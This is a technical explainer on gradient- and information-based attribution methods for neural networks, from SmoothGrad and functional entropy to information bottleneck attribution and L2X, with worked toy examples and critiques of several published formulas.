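SmoothGrad averages the gradients of f over noisy copies of the input. The result is the exact gradient of a different model, one that returns the average of f over those copies. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) groups input noise with other techniques that explain a smooth surrogate for the network. Whether the explanation is faithful to the network then depends on the size of the input changes the user cares about.

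Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, came to the surprising conclusion that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient at all. They expanded it as a Taylor series, which for a single feature begins

f′(x) + (σ²/2)·f‴(x) + …

and found the ordinary gradient plus terms with higher derivatives, but no separate term for smoothing. This seems to be a misreading of a correct formula, because the higher terms are the smoothing. In the sine example they add up to exactly the factor that shrinks the cosine.

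Two variants discard the sign. Squared SmoothGrad averages the squares of the gradients, so that positive and negative slopes can't cancel. VarGrad, as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) defines it, takes the variance of the gradients over the noisy copies. Since the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, the three scores are related:

squared SmoothGrad = (SmoothGrad)² + VarGrad

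For the sine example with σ = 0.01, the equation becomes 13.5 = 1 + 12.5, so more than nine tenths of the squared score comes from the ripple that SmoothGrad was designed to remove.

VarGrad measures only how much the gradient varies across the noisy copies of x. Seo and colleagues proved that it doesn't depend on the gradient at x, only on higher derivatives. For the investor's capital, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, the gradient is the same at every noisy copy, so its variance is zero and VarGrad gives both investments a score of 0, even though they make up all of the capital. A bright patch on a VarGrad map marks a place where the gradient varies a lot under noise, and the model's decision may or may not depend on that place.

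In Seo and colleagues' examples, VarGrad's maps were particularly sparse and looked better than the plain gradient's. They conjectured that higher derivatives may be connected with sensible explanations, but the maps' appearance is weak evidence for this.

(Noise can also go elsewhere. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) treats SmoothGrad together with NoiseGrad, which perturbs the network's weights, and FusionGrad, which perturbs both weights and input.)

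### Choosing the noise

Too little noise leaves the fluctuations, while too much averages over inputs that have little to do with the one being explained. Smilkov and colleagues recommended a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, still used 15% and 50 samples when they compared SmoothGrad with newer methods on photographs.

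At that level, many noisy copies are not valid images. A completely black pixel, for example, gets a brightness below zero in half of the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes much of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad's maps to these out-of-range values, and found some of this noise in almost every map it examined, with a share as high as 12.62%. Taking more samples doesn't help, because they come from the same noise distribution.

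### Functional entropy

SmoothGrad and its variants started as ways to get cleaner pictures, without a theory of what the resulting number measures. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2022), in *A Functional Information Perspective on Model Interpretation*, tried to supply one. They took f to be the probability of one class, which is never negative, and asked how much it varies when noise surrounds the input. Their measure is the functional entropy:

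Ent(f) = E[f·log f] − E[f]·log E[f]

where E is the average over the noisy inputs. It is zero if f is constant and positive otherwise. Despite the name, it differs from the entropy H of the model's answer. A model that returns 0.50 for every input has the largest possible H, 1 bit, and a functional entropy of zero.

The definition works for any random inputs, so the "not good" table can illustrate it. Suppose the four rows are equally likely and the model picks its answer at random according to the probability it computes. Among the cases in which the answer is "positive", the rows are no longer equally common:

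| Words the model sees | Share of all cases | Share of "positive" answers |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 25% | 25% |
| only "not" | 25% | 20% |
| only "good" | 25% | 45% |
| both | 25% | 10% |

The KL divergence of the last column from the middle one is 0.128 nats. This is how much the answer "positive" reveals, on average, about which words were visible. Multiplying by the average probability of "positive", 0.50, gives the functional entropy, 0.064 nats. In general,

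Ent(f) = E[f] · D(inputs given the answer ‖ all inputs)

Gat and colleagues leave out the factor E[f] by assuming for clarity that it equals 1. A class probability can average 1 only if it is always 1, and then the functional entropy is zero, so the factor matters for every real classifier. It makes the functional entropy of an unlikely class low even when the class's probability depends heavily on the input.

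*Removing Bias in Multi-modal Classifiers* (2020), which had used functional entropy to train networks, explains why it is hard to estimate. The entropy formula contains the logarithm of an average that can only be estimated by sampling, and the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is itself biased. This hardly matters for the toy table, where 100 random runs would underestimate the entropy by only about 1%. It matters more when the class is likely at only a few of the noisy inputs, because the estimated average then depends on whether the sample includes them. A more basic obstacle to using functional entropy for attribution is that it is one number for the whole input, while a heat map needs one for each feature.

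### A bound with one term per feature

The logarithmic Sobolev inequality, a result from mathematical analysis, addresses both problems. For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, independent for each feature, it guarantees that

Ent(f) ≤ ½ · E[ ‖∇f‖² / f ]

The average on the right is the functional Fisher information. It contains no logarithm, so ordinary sampling estimates it without bias. And since ‖∇f‖² is the sum of the squared slopes, it splits into one term per feature:

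score of feature i = E[ (∂f/∂zᵢ)² / f ]

This score is squared SmoothGrad with each noisy copy's term divided by the class probability, so copies where the class is unlikely get more weight. The bound also depends on the size of the noise. *Function approximation by neural nets in the mean-field regime* (2020) gives a version for noise of any variance, with that variance as an extra factor.

For an exponential function the bound is exact. Take f(z) = exp(az) with standard noise around zero. The average of f is exp(a²/2), and the average of f·log f is a²·exp(a²/2), so

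Ent(f) = a²·exp(a²/2) − (a²/2)·exp(a²/2) = (a²/2)·exp(a²/2)

On the other side, the slope is a·f, its square divided by f is a²·f, and half the average is again (a²/2)·exp(a²/2).

Gat and colleagues consider this a good sign, since classifiers compute their probabilities from exponentials. But a probability can't exceed 1, so it behaves like an exponential only while the class is unlikely. Take f(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−az)) at z = 0, where the class has probability 0.5. With a = 10, the functional entropy is 0.28 and the bound is 0.98. With a = 100, the curve is nearly a step, and the entropy rises only to 0.34 while the bound rises to about 10. So a feature with a sharp threshold can get a huge score mostly because of its steepness. Even where the bound is close, it limits only the total, so it doesn't establish that each feature's term measures that feature's part of the entropy.

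### Correlated noise and negative "information"

Neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to change together, so adding independent noise to each pixel makes a photograph speckled. Gat and colleagues therefore draw the noise from a Gaussian centred on x with a covariance matrix Σ, where Σᵢⱼ measures how features i and j vary together. They estimate Σ from data from the class they want to explain.

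The inequality carries over by a change of variables. One can write the correlated noise as √Σ·u, where u is standard noise, and apply the original bound to f as a function of u. By the chain rule the gradient with respect to u is √Σ·∇f, so its squared length is ∇f·Σ∇f, and

Ent(f) ≤ ½ · E[ (∇f · Σ∇f) / f ]

Splitting the product gives a new score:

score of feature i = E[ (∂f/∂zᵢ) · (Σⱼ Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂zⱼ) / f ]

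where the Σ with the single subscript j denotes summation. The per-feature formula that Gat and colleagues print lacks the division by f. Their definition of the total includes it, and so do both the independent-noise score and the covariance theorem on their conference slides. Without the division the scores don't add up to the total. If f hardly varies over the noise, the omission only rescales the map, but otherwise it can change the ranking, so anyone who reimplements the method should make sure that the program divides.

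A model with two features shows an odd consequence of the split. Let f = exp(z₁ − 0.5·z₂), and let the noise in each feature have variance 1. The slopes are f and −0.5·f, so every score is a constant times the average of f. The table leaves out that average.

| Noise | Score of z₁ | Score of z₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Correlation 0.8 | 0.60 | −0.15 | 0.45 |

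With correlated noise, the score is 1 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.60 for z₁ and −0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = −0.15 for z₂, or 133% and −33% of the total.

The score of −0.15 for z₂ is a Shapley value, the average of how much z₂ changes the total when it is added before z₁ and when it is added after. If the model used only z₂, its total would be 0.25. Adding z₂ to a model that already uses z₁ lowers the total from 1 to 0.45, a change of −0.55, because z₂ tends to rise with z₁ and cancels part of its effect. The average of +0.25 and −0.55 is −0.15. The scores are Shapley values for any number of features, because the formula divides each pair's interaction equally between the two, as Shapley values do. The score is not the amount of information that z₂ provides, since that can't be negative.

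The sign also doesn't show which way a feature pushes the decision. The model exp(−z₁ + 0.5·z₂) reverses both effects and has the same two scores. A negative score means that the feature tends to offset the others, given how the features vary together. A reader used to heat maps where blue means "evidence against the class" would misread it.

The score is zero for any feature the model ignores, whereas methods that fill in hidden features from correlated ones can give such a feature a nonzero score. If the model ignores z₂, its slope with respect to z₂ is zero, so the product is zero however strongly z₂ correlates with z₁.

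The covariance matrix strongly affected the scores in an image experiment by Gat and colleagues. Without it, the score ranked pixels almost as squared SmoothGrad did (a rank correlation of 0.95), but including it lowered the correlation to 0.13. Since each class has its own matrix, the maps for "horse" and "zebra" on the same photograph can differ partly because horses and zebras vary differently in the data, regardless of what the network does. The noise is also as large as the variation among images of the class, so the score no longer describes a small neighbourhood of the input.

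### Scoring a subset, and the cost of the matrix

Sometimes only part of the input needs an explanation, such as the stomach region of a body scan. Gat and colleagues then hold the other features at their observed values and draw noise for the chosen ones from the conditional distribution. For Gaussian noise this is again Gaussian, with covariance

Σ₁₁ − Σ₁₂ Σ₂₂⁻¹ Σ₂₁

where 1 stands for the chosen features and 2 for the fixed ones. In the two-feature example, fixing either feature reduces the variance of the other from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Separately explained, z₁ scores 0.36 and z₂ scores 0.09, again leaving out the average of f. Both are positive, as they must be for a single feature. (They happen to add up to 0.45 here, but with other correlations they would not match the joint total.)

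Gat and colleagues also state that averaging the conditional score over random values of the fixed features gives an upper bound on the functional entropy of the whole input. Their proof uses the gradient with respect to all the features. The claim fails if the gradient is taken only with respect to the chosen features, because a model that depends only on the fixed features has positive functional entropy but a gradient of zero with respect to the chosen ones.

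Scoring subsets also saves memory, because the covariance matrix has d² entries for d features. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so its matrix has about 23 billion entries and takes up 91 gigabytes at four bytes each. Using one matrix for all three colour channels cuts this to a ninth, about 10 gigabytes. A thousand photographs are also too few to estimate such a matrix reliably, because they can determine at most 999 independent directions of variation. Gat and colleagues add a little noise to the diagonal to make the matrix usable.

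For text, the method goes further and uses the same matrix, sized for a single word's embedding, at every position in the review. The matrix records how the numbers within an embedding vary together but has no entries for correlations between words. In "not good", the noise in "not" would be independent of the noise in "good", even though correlations between words were part of the argument for the method.

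### Reveal-IG: a path of narrowing noise

The earlier methods in this family all keep the noise at one level. Reveal-IG, which Murphy and Shrestha introduced in June 2026, starts with broad noise that contains almost no information about the input and gradually narrows it around the input. It applies the idea of integrated gradients to this process, but follows the model's average output instead of its output at single points.

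For images, each pixel value i has a Gaussian distribution with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. In units where pixel values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the data, the path starts at μᵢ = 0 and σᵢ = 1 and ends at μᵢ = xᵢ and a small σᵢ, typically 0.25. Let G be the average of f over images drawn from these distributions, and let ℓᵢ = log σᵢ². The score is

aᵢ = ∫₀¹ [ (∂G/∂μᵢ)·(dμᵢ/dt) + (∂G/∂ℓᵢ)·(dℓᵢ/dt) ] dt

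where t runs from 0 to 1 along the path. The first term credits the feature for the shift of its mean, and the second for the loss of uncertainty about it. To estimate the derivatives, the program writes each random pixel as μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ, with εᵢ standard noise, and differentiates through the network.

As with integrated gradients, the scores are complete, but they add up to the change in the average output, which is G at the end of the path minus G at the start. For example, with the single-feature model f(z) = z² and the input 1, G = μ² + σ². G rises from 1 at the start of the path to 1.0625 at the end, so the score is 0.0625, made up of +1 from the mean and −0.9375 from the narrowing of the noise. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 give 1 instead, because Reveal-IG compares the input with the whole population, in which the average of z² is already 1. The score is 0.0625 rather than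 0 because some noise remains at the end of the path, which raises G above the model's output of 1 for the input.

Narrowing the final noise further would close that gap, but it would also bring back the fluctuations of the raw gradient. Murphy and Shrestha saw the maps lose focus when the final σ fell below about 1/8.

For tabular data, the method replaces the Gaussian with actual values from the training set. It first draws each feature's value from all the data, then gradually gives more weight to values close to the observed one. Only these weights change along the path, so the method doesn't need to differentiate the model and also works for decision trees. It is slow, though. One explanation took about 1.5 seconds on a bike-rental dataset, compared with 1 to 3 milliseconds for integrated gradients, KernelSHAP or LIME. On a ResNet-50 image classifier, Reveal-IG took 1.1 seconds and integrated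 gradients took 0.165 seconds.

Murphy and Shrestha examined the method on functions of two features, which can be plotted in full. Completeness fixes the sum a₁ + a₂, so they plotted the difference a₁ − a₂, which shows how each method divides the credit. In one experiment they moved a bump in the function around a circle centred on the origin, while explaining the output at the fixed point (1, 1). The bump stayed far from that point, but the integrated gradients scores changed substantially when it crossed the straight line from the baseline to (1, 1), because integrated gradients adds up the slopes along that line. Reveal-IG showed the same effect more weakly, since its early, broad averages dilute a local bump.

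On 100 ImageNet photographs, integrated gradients likewise assigned most of their credit early in the path, far from the real image, while Reveal-IG assigned most of it late. But Reveal-IG's noise is independent for each pixel, so the averages include many images that could never occur. Gat and colleagues wanted to solve this problem with their covariance matrix.

SHAP had a different artifact. For a function made of concentric rings, which looks the same from every direction, its scores contained extra patterns aligned with the two axes. Murphy and Shrestha suspected that this came from revealing each feature all at once, so they split the reveal into k smaller steps and averaged over the possible orders, with k = 1 giving ordinary SHAP. As k grew, the extra patterns shrank towards the level that remains in Reveal-IG. This identifies the cause, but it doesn't make the smoother division more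 correct, and Murphy and Shrestha leave open whether the effect of the abrupt steps is desirable. Unlike SHAP, smaller steps also require choosing how to narrow the uncertainty at each step, and different choices give different scores that are equally complete.

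## Scores in bits of information

The scores based on functional entropy divide an upper bound for the whole input among its features. Other methods give each feature its own number of bits.

### Comparing log probabilities

In 2008 Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed scoring a feature by its information difference:

log₂ p(y|x) − log₂ p(y|x without feature i)

where p(y|x) is the model's probability of class y for the input x. Each doubling of the probability counts as 1 bit. In "not good", adding "not" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.20, so its score is log₂(0.20/0.90) = −2.17 bits. Adding "good" halves the probability from 0.40 to 0.20, which is −1.00 bit. But the two words together take it from 0.50 to 0.20, or −1.32 bits, so one-at-a-time removal double-counts on this scale too.

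Shapley averaging makes the word scores add up to the total. "Good" contributes log₂(0.90/0.50) = +0.85 bits when it is added first and −1.00 when it is added second, an average of −0.08. "Not" averages −1.25, and the two averages sum to −1.32, apart from rounding.

The sign of "good" has changed, though. Its Shapley value was +0.10 when the output was a probability. On a logarithmic scale the fall from 0.40 to 0.20 outweighs the rise from 0.50 to 0.90, so the same word in the same review now counts slightly against "positive". It also counts against "negative", with a Shapley value of −0.95 bits. That can't happen with plain probabilities, where the scores for two classes always mirror each other. (The logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), would restore the symmetry.)

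To get the probability "without feature i", the program averages the model's output over possible values of the feature. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, adapted this approach to images, called it prediction difference analysis, and tried it on photographs and MRI brain scans. They replace a patch with values sampled to fit the surrounding pixels, which keeps the image more realistic than a grey square does. But a patch scores close to zero if its surroundings predict it well, even when the network relies on it. In the collection of reviews where "good" and the exclamation mark always occur together, hiding "good" alone changes nothing, because the program infers "good" from the exclamation mark and puts it back. Both features score 0 bits, although the model checks only for "good".

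### Explaining uncertainty

A model's confidence may need explaining as much as its answer. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) applies the Shapley formula to the model's uncertainty. It defines v(S) as the entropy of the model's answer when only the features in S are visible, so a feature's score is its average effect on that entropy.

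For "not good", the entropy is 1 bit with both words hidden, 0.97 with only "not" visible, 0.47 with only "good" visible and 0.72 with both visible. The last row of the table gives the resulting scores.

| Score, in bits | "not" | "good" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information difference for "positive" | −2.17 | −1.00 | −3.17 |
| Shapley value, log probability of "positive" | −1.25 | −0.08 | −1.32 |
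| Shapley value, log probability of "negative" | +1.63 | −0.95 | +0.68 |
| Shapley value, entropy | +0.11 | −0.39 | −0.28 |

"Not" makes the model slightly less certain on average and "good" makes it more certain, even though "not" turned the answer to "negative". The entropy scores are correct, but anyone who read them as reasons for the answer would be misled. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) notes that each choice of v gives the Shapley value a different meaning. Entropy scores suit the uses that Watson and colleagues list, such as noticing that new data no longer resemble the training data or deciding which missing value is worth measuring.

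### Noise inside the network

*Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) introduced information bottleneck attribution (IBA). Instead of hiding parts of the input, IBA adds noise inside the network to find where it doesn't harm the prediction.

An image network turns a photograph into a series of grids. Each location in a grid holds many numbers, called activations, which depend mainly on one area of the photograph. IBA takes the activations R at one intermediate layer and replaces each of them with a mixture:

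Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

The noise ε has the same mean and variance as that activation has across the data. With λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and with λ = 0 only noise gets through. The later layers then run on Z, with their weights unchanged. The program chooses a λ for every activation by minimizing

loss = cross-entropy + β · information

The cross-entropy is −log of the probability that the network gives the target class, so it is small when that probability is still high. The information term is the sum, over all activations, of the KL divergence between the distribution of Z for this image and that of pure noise. The parameter β sets how heavily the information let through is penalised.

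For one activation the divergence has a simple formula. Let r be the activation's distance from its mean, in standard deviations. On this scale Z has mean λr and standard deviation 1 − λ, while pure noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The divergence in nats is

−ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²r²] − ½

With r = 2 and λ = 0.5, the score is 0.693 + 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.82 nats, or 1.18 bits. With r = 0 and the same λ, it is 0.46 bits. IBA mixes the same proportion of noise into both activations, but the first gets a higher score because it is more unusual. To make a heat map, the program adds the bits of all activations at each location and stretches the grid to the size of the photograph.

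IBA fits the values of λ to each image separately. They start at 0.993, so almost everything gets through, and the program improves them in 10 steps. Each step uses 10 copies of the image with different noise, for 100 runs in all. The program also blurs the values of λ across neighbouring locations, because some layers skip parts of their input, which would otherwise produce a grid pattern in the map.

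Schulz and colleagues also trained a second network, the readout version, to predict λ from the activations at several depths. Once trained, it needs only one pass per image, but they recommend the per-image fit, which did better in their tests. They report that their methods beat ten older ones in five of six settings on image benchmarks.

### What the bits count

IBA's bits measure how much information the noisy activations carry about the original activations, not about the image's class. Identifying one of 1,000 classes takes at most 10 bits. One of Schulz and colleagues' maps, for a photograph of monkeys, assigns up to 3 bits to each pixel on the faces. Four pixels at that maximum total 12 bits, more than identifying the class could require.

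The number of bits also depends heavily on β. The following results are for the per-image fit on ResNet-50, an image classifier, where k is the number of activations in the layer:

| β | Information per activation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1/k | 0.525 | 96.3% |
| 1/k | 0.248 | 100% |
| 10/k | 0.098 | 98.4% |
| 100/k | 0.019 | 42.7% |

Across the first three rows, the network nearly always recognises the class, but the information falls by more than 80%. A statement such as "this region provided 2 bits" therefore means little without the value of β.

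The intact network classified only 76.0% of the images correctly. The bottleneck raises this to nearly 100% because the program uses the target class to choose λ and can suppress activations that favor other classes. The map therefore explains an answer that the network didn't originally give on about a fifth of the images. The readout version isn't given the class in advance, and with β = 10/k it classified 66.0% correctly.

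Schulz and colleagues present bits as an absolute scale for comparing models and images, but one entry in their results casts some doubt on that scale. At the starting value of λ, the formula above gives an average of 5.00 nats per activation, while their table lists 2.500, exactly half. A constant factor wouldn't change how a map looks, but it would affect comparisons of bits across programs.

The scale also relies on an approximation. The exact mutual information between R and Z requires the distribution of Z over all images, which is too hard to compute. Schulz and colleagues replace it with a normal distribution that treats activations as independent. They prove that the average score is then an upper bound on the true mutual information. Neighbouring activations often carry overlapping information, which the approximation counts more than once.

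Overestimating the information makes the penalty on it too large, so the program adds more noise during the fit and may hide the evidence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, showed this with a photograph of a broom. As they moved the bottleneck towards the input, where the approximation is worse, the broom gradually disappeared from the map.

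### What zero bits guarantees

Schulz and colleagues claim a guarantee that the network can reach its decision without the regions that score close to zero. For a score of exactly zero, the argument is sound and doesn't need the upper bound. The divergence is zero only if λ = 0, which means that the later layers received only noise from that activation. If the network still recognised the class, it didn't need that activation.

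The guarantee applies only to the network with the bottleneck in place. Schulz and colleagues note that the information "might still be used when no noise is added". If a photograph shows two dogs, one may be enough for the answer "dog". The program then saves bits by masking the other with noise, which therefore scores zero even if the intact network used both dogs.

More troubling, the word with the largest effect on the intact model can score zero bits. Suppose a bottleneck on the words of "not good" is used to explain the class "positive". Hiding "not" raises the probability of "positive" from 0.20 to 0.90 and lets less information through, so both parts of the loss improve. The program will therefore hide "not" whatever the value of β. It scores zero bits because its effect was to lower the probability of the class.

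Real scores are small rather than exactly zero, and they add up. A thousand locations with 0.01 bits each carry 10 bits, enough to identify one of 1,000 classes. The guarantee also applies only to activations in an intermediate layer, not to the pixels beneath them on the heat map. By that layer, information from a tree in the background may have spread to neighbouring locations, so a zero over the tree doesn't prove that the network doesn't need the tree's pixels.

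### Moving the bottleneck

Zhang and colleagues tried to solve the last problem by putting the bottleneck on the input. Their method, InputIBA, first runs ordinary IBA at a deep layer, where the approximation is better. It then trains a small generative model to find noise for the pixels that produces the same distribution of activations at that layer. A second bottleneck, on the pixels, uses this noise instead of the crude normal distribution. The map has the same resolution as the photograph, but computing it took 24 seconds per image on the network they used. The method still assumes that pixels are independent.

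Zhang and colleagues measured how much of each map's heat fell inside boxes that people had drawn around the objects. InputIBA scored 0.476 and IBA 0.356. But guided backpropagation, which they describe as reconstructing image features instead of explaining the prediction, scored 0.421. A high score shows that a map is plausible, but an unfaithful map can also get one. InputIBA also outperformed IBA and the other methods in a test that inserts and deletes pixels. On a text network that reads words in sequence, IBA gave high scores to every word of a sample film review, while InputIBA picked out relevant words.

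Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, kept the bottleneck inside the network and applied it to BERT, a language model. They removed the top-scoring 11% of tokens (words or pieces of words) and recorded how far the probability of the target class fell:

| Dataset | IBA | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.229 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
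| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?), matched | 0.374 | 0.226 | 0.244 |
| RTE (the same task, other data) | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.033 |

IBA did best on the first three datasets and worst of the three methods on AG News. The bottleneck was placed after layer 9. When Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test on 1,000 film reviews with the bottleneck at different depths, layers 1, 8 and 9 gave the best results, so the lead on IMDB depends partly on a good choice of layer. They also point out that tokens are still distinct at layer 1. By layer 9 each position has absorbed information from the others, so a high score for "liked" applies to everything the network has stored at that position.

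Different layers can give conflicting maps. In *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran IBA at every second layer of a network that processes images as patches. In one photograph, it highlighted a barrel at one layer and parts of the wheels at others. No layer was best for most images. Their method, CoIBA, puts bottlenecks in many layers at once, such as layers 4 to 12, and gives each patch a single λ that applies in all of them.

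CoIBA did better than IBA and the other methods in the CoIBA paper's deletion and insertion tests on all ten networks. On the standard ViT-B network, its deletion score was 13.01, against 17.23 for IBA (lower is better), and its insertion score was 62.58, against 59.06 (higher is better).

Hong and colleagues claim that what CoIBA discards is unnecessary in every targeted layer. With λ = 0 this holds by construction, since the patch's position then contains only noise in all those layers. But information can already have moved to other positions before the first bottleneck. To avoid choosing a β for every layer, they penalize only the information that passes the first bottleneck, arguing that it is at least the average over all the bottlenecks. This can fail because later layers also pass on the noise that the first bottleneck added. For example, if an activation is +1 or −1 with equal probability,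 λ is 0.9, and the next layer copies its input, the first bottleneck passes 1 bit but the second passes about 1.4 bits, of which 0.4 are about the first one's noise.

### Other targets and other noise

Models such as CLIP, which match images with captions, have no class label to use in the cross-entropy. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) uses the other half of the pair as the target instead. A bottleneck on the image keeps the information that makes the image's representation similar to the caption's, and a second bottleneck does the same for the caption. An explanation took 100 runs and 1.2 seconds, compared with about 2,300 runs and 7.8 seconds for RISE.

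One of their tests counts how often the match improves when only the highlighted content remains. For web images the new method scored 41.6% and the best older method 37.4%. For text it lost to methods that hide random sets of words: KernelSHAP scored 46.9% on web captions, against 38.6%, and RISE scored 57.2% on descriptions of chest X-rays, against 35.5%. Wang and colleagues explain that a short text has few enough combinations for such methods to search thoroughly. They also found their maps sensitive to the layer, β and the amount of noise. They suggest choosing these settings with a retraining test that is also one of the tests in their comparison, which could favour their method there. (*Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025) proposes another bottleneck for such models.)

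At the AAAI conference in 2025, Chen, Li and colleagues presented *Diffusion Models for Attribution*, which avoids the assumption of a normal distribution. They use a classical result that connects information with the difficulty of removing noise:

I(γ) = ½ ∫₀^γ mmse(γ′) dγ′

where γ is the ratio of signal to noise, and mmse is the smallest average squared error with which any procedure could reconstruct the clean signal. One network chooses a noise level for each pixel value while the classifier has to keep recognising the image. A second network, of the kind that image generators use to remove noise, estimates the reconstruction error.

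The printed formula for the final scores doesn't match this result. It integrates over the logarithm of γ and starts where this logarithm is 0, which means signal and noise are equally strong, but the information is zero only when there is no signal. A pixel at that starting point scores zero, although it would still carry half a bit if its value were normally distributed and considered alone. Noisier pixels would get negative scores. A score of zero from the formula as printed therefore doesn't mean that a pixel carries no information.

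Chen and colleagues started from an image of pure noise and restored pixel values in order of their scores until the classifier was 90% confident. Their method needed 2.5% of the values, InputIBA 13.2%, IBA 16.5% and integrated gradients 99.5%. However, the test closely resembles what their method optimises, since its first network learns to keep the class recognisable while noise covers the rest of the image. An image that is 97.5% noise is also clearly off-distribution, so the classifier's confidence on it may be poor evidence of how it recognises an ordinary photograph.

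All these methods add noise to a network that was trained without it, so they don't show what the intact network uses. An alternative is to make the bottleneck part of the model from the start. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) trains image transformers with bottlenecks that limit the information patches exchange. This approach doesn't help explain a network that already exists.

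### Zero for duplicated features

Zero has yet another meaning in a method for strongly related features, which Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) introduced in *MCIR*. For each feature they select a small group of closely related ones, its neighbours, and compute the ratio

MCIR = (information the feature adds to its neighbours) / (information the feature and its neighbours provide together)

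Both quantities are mutual information with the model's output, so the score lies between 0 and 1. A score of 0.3 means that 30% of the group's information about the output is available only from this feature. Unlike the other scores in this section, this one describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset and can't explain a single decision.

If two features are exact copies, both score zero, because neither adds information once the other is known. In the collection of reviews, the exclamation mark and "good" are neighbours that together provide 1 bit about the model's answer. Either one alone provides that whole bit, so MCIR gives both a score of zero, even though "good" is the only word the model checks. The zeros are correct as measures of unique information, but deleting every feature that scores zero would remove the whole basis of the decision.

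Sengupta and colleagues found the clearest advantage over SHAP and other methods when they added near-copies of features to the data. On real data the comparisons were mixed. They stress that estimates of conditional information become unreliable with many neighbours or few samples, so they keep the groups small. The choice of neighbours also affects the score. The score for "good" would rise from 0 to 1 if its group left out the exclamation mark and contained only words unrelated to the model's answer.

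## Selecting the few features that carry the most information

A heat map scores every word of a review, but a reader may want only the ten words that reveal the most about the model's answer. L2X, which Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning to Explain*, returns such a set. It trains a selector network to pick a user-chosen number, k, of features from any input. After training, each explanation takes one pass through the selector, while LIME and KernelSHAP run the model thousands of times per input.

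### The best set of k features

L2X looks for the features that share the most mutual information with the model's answer. If X_S stands for the picked features and Y for the answer, the goal is to maximize I(X_S; Y) over all selectors that pick k features. Chen and colleagues proved that the best selector picks, for each input x, the set S with the lowest value of

E[ log 1/p(Y | x_S) ]

where Y follows the model's probabilities for the full input. This is the average surprise at the model's answer for someone who sees only the features in S.

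Suppose the table for "not good" gives the probabilities p(Y | x_S). The model answers "positive" with probability 0.20, but someone who sees only "not" expects that answer with probability 0.40. Their average surprise is 0.2·log₂(1/0.4) + 0.8·log₂(1/0.6) = 0.85 bits. The average is 2.69 bits for someone who sees only "good", 1 bit for someone who sees neither word and 0.72 bits for someone who sees both. With k = 1, the best selector therefore picks "not". Seeing only "good" is worse than seeing neither word because it makes the reader confident in the wrong answer.

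The probability p(Y | x_S) is hard to compute, since it averages the model's answer over all inputs that share the picked features, and each set needs its own average. There are more than 10¹⁹ ways to pick ten words from 400. L2X therefore trains another network, the predictor q, to guess the answer from inputs in which zeros replace the other features. On average, no guess can beat the true probabilities, so

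E[log p(Y | X_S)] ≥ E[log q(Y | X_S)]

Adding the entropy of Y to both sides gives the mutual information on the left and a variational lower bound on it on the right. L2X trains both networks together to raise this bound. It needs inputs and the model's outputs for them, but no correct labels.

### Training through a random choice

Training by gradients requires smooth changes, but a small change in the selector's weights usually leaves the picked features the same and occasionally swaps one for another. L2X uses a smooth substitute called the Gumbel-softmax. Let pᵢ be the selector's probability for feature i. For each feature the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes Gᵢ = −log(−log u). The feature with the largest log pᵢ + Gᵢ is then feature i with probability exactly pᵢ. Instead of picking that one feature, the program gives every feature a weight:

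Cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ)

The lower the temperature τ, the closer the weights come to a clear choice. If two features have the sums 0.5 and 0.3, their weights are 0.55 and 0.45 at τ = 1, but 0.88 and 0.12 at τ = 0.1. Chen and colleagues used τ = 0.1 in all their experiments.

To pick k features, the program draws k such lists of weights, keeps the largest weight for each feature, and multiplies the features by these weights before passing them to the predictor. Two lists may give the most weight to the same feature, so the program can pick fewer than k. After training, the program drops the randomness and returns the k features that the selector ranks highest.

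### Artificial data, film reviews and digits

Chen and colleagues tested L2X on four artificial datasets where they knew which of ten features determined the label. In one, the label depends on the product of two features, so neither is informative alone. In another, one feature decides which of two groups of four features matters. L2X ranked the true features best on this switching dataset and on one with a sum of nonlinear terms. On the product dataset, L2X, KernelSHAP and one other method did best, and all methods were nearly perfect on the fourth.

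These results may depend on having a lot of training data. Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps (2026) tested L2X on similar data in *Hide&Seek*. In the product dataset, L2X found only 30% of the true features after training on 10,000 examples, but all of them after training on a million.

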